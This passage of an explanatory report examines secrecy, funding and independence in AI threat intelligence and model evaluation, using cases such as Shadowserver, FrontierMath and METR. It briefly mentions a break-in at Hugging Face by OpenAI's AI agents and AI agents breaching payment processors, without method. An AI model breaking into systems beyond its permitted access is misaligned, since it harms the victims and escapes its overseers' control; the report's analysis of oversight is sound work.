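Anthropic has published cryptographic findings when it thought publication was safe. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), released in July, described two attacks that did not affect any system in use. In late November Anthropic published further findings about the mathematics behind the newer standards, and within days outside cryptographers judged that they did not threaten cryptography in use. But nobody outside could examine the secret findings, so rumours spread, and Soghoian worries that panic will push organisations into rushed upgrades that cause failures of their own.

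Publication would let experts check how serious the weaknesses are. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that checking is easy when an attack runs in a few hours, because the finder can share the code for anyone to try. Subtler results need a formal proof, and an expert still has to confirm that the proof is about the right question. Publishing the dates as well would show how long the government and the companies waited before warning the public.

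For now, the closest thing to an outside check comes from Britain's cybersecurity agency. Whitehouse said the discovery was new and valid. But he had learned of it from the US government through classified channels, and he referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA.

Secrecy can also protect people only for a limited time. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months of each other, and a third laboratory, perhaps in a country that won't tell anyone, may soon do the same.

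### Four tests for keeping a secret

Taken together, the cases suggest four tests for legitimate secrecy: a stated reason, an end date, access based on need rather than payment, and a record that others can review later. These tests are not an established standard, but they can also be applied to the licences under which vendors sell threat intelligence.

| | Project Glasswing | Cryptography findings | Typical vendor licence |
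|---|---|---|---|
| Stated reason | The model could help attackers | None given for withholding the methods, though they would probably help attackers | Security, though revenue is also a reason |
| End date | About 90 days for each flaw | None announced | None, even for old indicators |
| Access by need | Mostly, as judged by Anthropic | Partly; the public doesn't know who received briefings | No, by payment |
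| Reviewable record | Fingerprints of some flaws, but no full list of members | Discovery dates withheld | None |

A company that withholds details of a weakness should say what harm publishing them would do and to whom, which it can do without pointing attackers to the weakness. "Security" alone is too vague, because it could excuse almost anything. In their statement, Anthropic and OpenAI don't explain why they are withholding their methods. The likely reason is that publishing them would help attackers, and the companies could have said so without naming the affected systems.

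The end date needn't be 90 days. For the cryptography findings, it could depend on progress in replacing the old mathematics, but the companies and the government should also have a fixed day, say 30 June 2027, when they must either publish or explain the delay. Some knowledge, such as a method that would help someone make a pathogen more dangerous, may never be safe to publish. In that case an inspector with clearance should review the secret every year, because otherwise nobody would notice when the reason for keeping it no longer applied.

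Access can be based on need and still cost money. Once Glasswing participants use up their credits, Anthropic charges them $25 per million units of text they put into Mythos Preview and $125 per million units it produces. Checking a large program might use 100 million units of input and 10 million of output, which would cost $3,750. That is a small expense for a bank but a large one for a volunteer. Charging is fair as long as it doesn't decide who gets access or who hears first, so the volunteer needs a grant or a free place.

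Anthropic has already shown how to keep a reviewable record of a flaw without revealing it. For many unrepaired flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a document. Nobody can reconstruct the document from the fingerprint, but once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and confirm that the company had written exactly that text by April. People would also notice if Anthropic never released the document behind a fingerprint, which makes it harder to hide an embarrassing case. A fingerprint doesn't prove that the flaw was real or that Anthropic told the right people, so the company would still need a private log of its warnings.

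The same method would work for AI misuse. When an AI company bans the payroll gang, it could publish a fingerprint of its case file and warn the clinics privately the same day. Months later, an auditor could recompute the fingerprint to confirm that the company hadn't changed the file.

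## How could the work be paid for and kept independent?

A mix of public and commercial services would probably work best. Public money or a compulsory levy would pay for basic facts that anyone can read, and private firms would sell analysis built on those facts, as weather forecasters do. Keeping the work independent is harder than paying for it, because AI companies hold most of the evidence about their models and can set the terms for sharing it.

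### Four ways to pay

| | Commercial subscription | Members' group | Grant-funded non-profit | Public agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Customers | Members, in dues and intelligence | Foundations, governments and companies | Taxpayers |
| Who sets priorities | The vendor, following what customers buy | Members | Staff, within what donors will fund | Officials and legislators |
| Who may read the results | Subscribers, apart from some free reports | Members | Usually everyone | Whoever the agency chooses |
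| How it typically fails | It leaves out people who can't pay | It leaves out people with nothing to contribute | A big donor leaves | Few people use it, or a government cuts it |
| Example | Recorded Future: over 1,900 clients, over $300 million a year | Cyber Threat Alliance: a few dozen security vendors | Shadowserver: over 10,000 organisations, about $5 million a year | The US government's indicator exchange: 105 participants, about $12 million a year |

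Subscriptions raise the most money. SiliconANGLE (2024) put Recorded Future's annual revenue above $300 million when Mastercard agreed to buy it, or about $158,000 per client. The company had more than quadrupled its client list in five years, so many large organisations evidently consider the service worth the price.

The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit, scans the internet for exposed and infected computers and sends their owners free daily reports. According to Shadowserver's *Alliance & Funding Drive* (2025), the foundation cost $400,000 a month to run and served more than 9,000 organisations, or roughly $530 a year for each. A clinic could afford that. The comparison with Recorded Future makes Shadowserver look like better value than it is, though, because Shadowserver's reports are mostly automatic and don't come with an analyst who answers questions.

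However, fewer than 1% of the roughly 9,000 organisations Shadowserver served gave it any money. The rest were free-riding, and the service survives only because a few organisations are willing to pay for everyone.

### When a donor leaves

Shadowserver nearly closed in early 2020. Its appeal for help, *Read First*, explains that its American operation had come to depend on one company, Cisco, which withdrew as main funder at the end of February. Shadowserver immediately lost four of its seven donated American staff and had until 26 May to move 1,340 servers to a new data centre. It needed $2.1 million to get through the year.

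Shadowserver survived and has since spread its financial risk. It now serves more than 10,000 organisations, including 201 national response teams, and its main source of money since October 2022 has been an alliance of partners who pay from $10,000 to more than $250,000 (Shadowserver, 2026). The alliance's terms give each partner one to ten votes on which exposed services to scan, which threats to disrupt and which kinds of decoy computer to run, though urgent needs can override the votes.

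A $250,000 Shadowserver partner pays 25 times as much as a $10,000 one but gets only ten times as many votes, which limits the influence the richest can buy. The thousands of organisations that pay nothing get no votes. Some partners can also try new kinds of report before the public sees them, so payment affects who gets information first. Shadowserver could correct this cheaply by inviting a few hospitals and charities to the same trials.

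Donors can also pool their money, so that no single one controls a project. *Announcing the 2026 Common Good Cyber Fund Grantees* (Afonso, 2026) describes a fund that five governments, a philanthropy and the Internet Society jointly support. In December it awarded 14 non-profits $3.85 million over two years. Access Now and ARTICLE 19 will each get $300,000, largely to help activists and journalists who face surveillance and hacking, who are among the people vendors' public reports tend to leave out. But the sums are small. A year of the fund's grants would cover Shadowserver's running costs for less than five months.

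### Free weather data and paid forecasts

Weather forecasting combines a free public service with a commercial market. In the United States, the National Weather Service runs radars, launches balloons, and issues forecasts and storm warnings. It costs taxpayers a little over $1.3 billion a year, or about $4 per American, not counting satellites. Anyone may use its data, including firms that compete with it. Countries also exchange essential weather data for free under agreements through the World Meteorological Organization, a United Nations agency.

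Private firms such as AccuWeather combine public weather data with their own models and sell advice to particular customers. A railway might pay for a warning about one stretch of track, and an electricity company for a forecast of tomorrow's demand. Free forecasts don't put these firms out of business, because they charge for applying the data to a customer's problem.

Free data may even make the private market bigger. Peter Weiss of the US weather service estimated in 2002 that American private weather firms earned about ten times as much as European ones, at a time when many European services charged for data. Weiss's employer had an interest in that conclusion, and other differences between the markets may explain part of the gap. Europe has since moved towards the American approach. In October 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which runs one of the best global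 models, made its full range of current forecast data free to use. Customers who want fast, guaranteed delivery still pay for it.

The public layer also needs political protection. In 2005 a senator from Pennsylvania, AccuWeather's home state, proposed an unsuccessful bill to stop the National Weather Service from offering most products that private firms could supply. In 2025 the service lost more than 500 staff to government cuts, and some sites launched fewer weather balloons, which collect data that private forecasters also depend on.

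### What AI's free layer would contain

For AI, the public layer would have three parts:

- Basic incident facts, such as what happened and when, what kind of organisation suffered, and whether a user or the model itself caused the harm.
- Indicators from accounts that AI companies have banned, published after likely victims have had a warning.
- Counts of banned accounts and warned victims, with the same definitions for every company.

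Firms could still sell almost everything customers say they value in paid intelligence, including explanations, answers to questions and someone to watch the network. For example, a bank would learn from the free layer that gangs are using AI agents against payment systems, then pay a vendor to work out whether its own systems are exposed.

Shadowserver has already built a small part of this layer. Its *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) describes daily scans for 15 tools that let AI agents probe and break into systems. On 23 November, Shadowserver found about 4,200 exposed copies, nearly half of them in Asia. Anyone can see the number in each country, and Shadowserver shares the individual addresses in its free reports. Over two weeks, its decoy computers received traffic from more than 80 addresses that were running such tools.

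These counts measure visible tools, not attacks. Security teams use many of the same tools to test their own systems, and a careful criminal won't leave one visible to a scan. The total also jumped by about 500 in a day when one tool became much more common. Still, the counts are evidence of AI misuse that doesn't depend on an AI company's goodwill.

The weather comparison fails in three ways. First, governments own many of the radars and satellites that collect weather data, but AI companies own their usage logs, so public funding would work only if the law also required companies to report the data. Second, gangs can read threat intelligence and change their methods in response, whereas a forecast doesn't change the weather. Third, anyone can check a forecast the next day, but few customers test the threat intelligence they buy. The private layer would therefore be less reliable than private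 weather forecasting unless somebody tested the vendors' claims.

A modest exchange with 30 staff at $250,000 each and $4.5 million for computers and audits might cost $12 million a year, about the same as the US government's existing indicator exchange. The money could come from taxes or from the AI companies. If ten companies shared it equally, each would pay $1.2 million, which is little for a company that trains the most powerful models.

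### Credit ratings and the party that pays

The record of credit-rating agencies suggests that it is dangerous to let companies both pay for their own scrutiny and choose who does it. These agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Investors bought ratings by subscription until about 1970, when the agencies began charging the companies whose bonds they rated. A common explanation is that photocopiers let investors share ratings without paying. Threat intelligence vendors now prevent such sharing with contract clauses that restrict redistribution.

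The change gave agencies a reason to please the companies they rated. In a 2012 paper, John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie compared Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) ratings of the same corporate bonds during the 1970s. Moody's started charging issuers in 1970, but S&P waited until 1974. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average. After S&P switched, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

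The damage was much greater in the market for mortgage securities, where banks brought the agencies a lot of business and could choose whichever one gave the best rating. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that in 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day. Moody's later downgraded 83% of that year's top-rated ones. The agencies also relied on models that badly underestimated how far house prices could fall, so fees weren't the only cause.

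Congress tightened the rules for credit rating agencies in 2010. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) now inspects the agencies every year, and they must keep sales staff out of rating decisions and publish their track records. S&P paid $1.375 billion in 2015 to settle claims over its pre-crisis ratings, and Moody's paid about $864 million in 2017. But issuers still pay for most ratings, and the same three agencies dominate the market.

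There is little evidence that the rules made ratings better. A 2015 study of corporate bonds by Valentin Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang found that after the 2010 law, agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings, and investors learned less from their downgrades. We would expect this if the agencies were mainly protecting themselves from blame. An AI evaluator penalized only for missing a danger might likewise call every model dangerous.

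The Senate had voted for a more promising idea, from Senator Al Franken, in which an independent board would assign an agency to rate each new mortgage security or similar product. The issuer would still have paid but couldn't have chosen the agency. The final law replaced this with a study, and the SEC never adopted the plan. A 2002 law on company audits had already used part of this approach. It set up a body to oversee auditors, funded by a fee that listed companies must pay even if they dislike the body's findings.

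### Who pays the people who test AI models?

Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, ran into trouble over money from OpenAI in 2024. It had created FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. In December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25%, compared with less than 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI disclosed only after that announcement that OpenAI had funded the test.

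A post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, then brought the arrangement to wider attention. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known who was paying. Fortune (2025) reported that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them and could see the solutions, except those to 50 problems that Epoch AI was still preparing as a secret check. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly. Epoch AI could have told the mathematicians that an AI company was involved, but didn't do so systematically. OpenAI promised not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally.

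None of this shows that o3's score was false, and Epoch AI's lead mathematician said at the time that he thought it was genuine. But readers in December 2024 had no way of knowing that the company announcing the score had access to most of the answers.

Epoch AI is much more open now. Its public list, *Funders*, gives the dates and amounts of donations and names its clients, including OpenAI, which commissioned two more pieces of FrontierMath work in 2026. Before taking on a client, Epoch AI considers whether it will have full editorial independence, and it has committed to disclosing sponsorship and any access to data.

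The list doesn't give the amounts that clients paid, so readers can't tell how much Epoch AI depends on OpenAI. It may also leave out contracts worth less than $30,000. Epoch AI invests part of its money in AI and semiconductor shares, which gives it a small stake in the industry it measures. It argues that gains would help it most in the scenarios where its work matters most. About 95% of the donations listed with an amount came from one foundation, Coefficient Giving, which leaves Epoch AI dependent on one funder, as Shadowserver was in 2020.

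METR, which tests AI agents and helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, is stricter about who funds it. It has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. Its donors include foundations, individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the EU's AI Office. It names many donors but doesn't say how much each gave. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) lists funding among the subjects that its internal secrecy levels cover.

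METR does accept free access to AI companies' models, which can be worth a lot. At the prices Anthropic charges for Mythos Preview, a thousand tests as large as the $3,750 code check described earlier would cost $3.75 million. A company could make METR's work much more expensive by ending that access, although METR would still have its donors.

Access gives companies more influence over evaluators than money does. For a pilot study in early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and much private information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* discloses the compromises this involved. Any company could withdraw without the public knowing, and companies could remove private details about themselves. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim if it was neither easy to defend nor very relevant, and it avoided inviting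 comparisons between companies, partly to preserve its relationships with them.

METR still got more than earlier evaluators had. The companies had no right to approve the published report, and METR says its conclusions stand. But an evaluator that accepts no payment can still lose its access, so independent funding needs to come with a legal right to see the evidence.

### Contract reforms and what they cost

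Hagen, who found that most vendors forbid customers to pass intelligence on, makes eight proposals for organisations that buy it:

1. Permission to share indicators and findings with trusted partners for defence.
2. The right to export data in bulk, including old data.
3. Notice before the vendor changes its automated connections.
4. Documented links to the customer's other security tools.
5. Clear prices, and a right to export data when the contract ends.
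6. Clear rules on where the data may be stored and used.
7. A minimum that the vendor must deliver.
8. At least one second source.

Most of these terms protect the buyer. They matter because Hagen found that prices can rise by more than 15% to 20% at renewal, and at 20% a $300,000 subscription would cost $432,000 after two renewals. But only the first term would directly help the clinic that has no subscription. Hagen admits that some of the terms may be hard to negotiate, and a single hospital probably couldn't get them. Governments could, because many are vendors' clients and could refuse to buy from any vendor that rejects the first term.

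Vendors might find a narrower version easier to accept. A customer could share the relevant indicators and a short description of the method, but not the full report, with any organisation it reasonably believes is under attack. In the earlier example, 20 large firms paid $40,000 each for a report that cost $500,000 to produce. The seller would still cover its costs if seven of them cancelled because they expected free warnings. Few would cancel, since a warning during an attack is a poor substitute for preparing beforehand.

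Vendors could also publish indicators for free after a delay of, say, 30 days. By then a gang has probably abandoned its web addresses, so subscribers would lose little of the advantage they pay for. A clinic could still search its old records for the addresses and discover that somebody had stolen its passwords a month earlier. The US government has accepted similar delays when buying weather data from private satellite companies. Delayed release may work less well for full reports, because they stay useful longer and more subscribers might wait for the free copy.

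Publishing a firm's funders and clients takes almost no staff time, but it can lose the firm customers who want secrecy. A vendor could publish the share of its income that comes from each government and from AI companies, name any client that provides more than 5%, and show the full list to an auditor. Readers could then see whether the vendor had reason to avoid naming a particular country. Evaluators of AI models should publish all their funders and clients, including amounts and any free use of models, because their value depends mostly on their reputation for independence.

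Governments could also buy access for small organisations. In the example, a government could offer the seller a single sum, perhaps $100,000, for the right to send the report to all 980 small organisations, which would gain $490,000 from it in total. The seller would earn extra money for supplying organisations that would never have bought at full price, provided they didn't pass the report to the large ones.

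A report doesn't help a clinic that has nobody to read it, so the money may be better spent on protecting the clinic directly. DEF CON Franklin, a volunteer project that grew out of a hackers' conference, is seeking grants to pay security vendors to protect rural water utilities (Geller, 2026, *Civil-society initiative will pay cybersecurity vendors to protect rural water systems*). Its founder thinks the federal government will ultimately have to take over.

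### Two cases compared

The four arrangements perform very differently on misuse and on model incidents. SOCRadar's *AI Agents Breach Payment Processors* (2026) describes a recent case of misuse. The vendor says it found an attacker's exposed server and learned that AI agents had broken into three payment processors and stolen the details of 737,793 cards. This is its own account, in a free report that also advertises its services. The attackers used two tools, Strix and Cairn, that Shadowserver's scans also look for. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is an example of a model incident.

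| | Speed | Coverage | Independence | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Card theft** | | | | |
| Subscription | Fast for subscribers | What the vendor happens to find | May favour cases that impress buyers | Strong, but other processors wait for a free report |
| Members' group | Same day, if a member reports it | Members' evidence only | Members may hide embarrassing details | Strong |
| Non-profit | Daily reports to anyone who signs up | Exposed tools and traffic to decoys | Donors influence what it scans | Public sees only totals by country |
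| Public agency | Slow, unless victims must report | Could add police and intelligence records | Free of vendors, exposed to politics | Strong, if staff are careful |
| **Hugging Face break-in** | | | | |
| Subscription | Fast, if the victim is a client | The attack, but not whose model did it | Weak, if the AI company is a client | Contract may hide the client's name |
| Members' group | Only once the developer recognises it | What the developer admits | Weak, since members are judging each other | Strong, and the victim may be outside |
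| Non-profit | Weeks later | Whatever logs the developer provides | Good on money, weak on access | Agreed with the developer |
| Public agency | Within days, if the law requires a report | Any logs it can demand | Strong, if the company can't choose the examiner | Can keep private data back and publish the cause |

In the card theft case, the vendor and the non-profit complement each other. SOCRadar found one server and could explain what had happened on it, while Shadowserver can warn thousands of organisations about the tools without explaining any particular crime. A public agency would add most by requiring processors to report thefts and passing the warning to organisations that don't subscribe to any threat intelligence service.

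In the Hugging Face case, only a public agency with legal powers could have demanded OpenAI's records from May, which METR and Redwood Research didn't get to study. The agency could hire METR or a similar group instead of employing all the experts itself, choose which company each group examines, and pay for the work from a levy on every developer. The evaluator would then lose nothing by publishing an unflattering claim about a developer.
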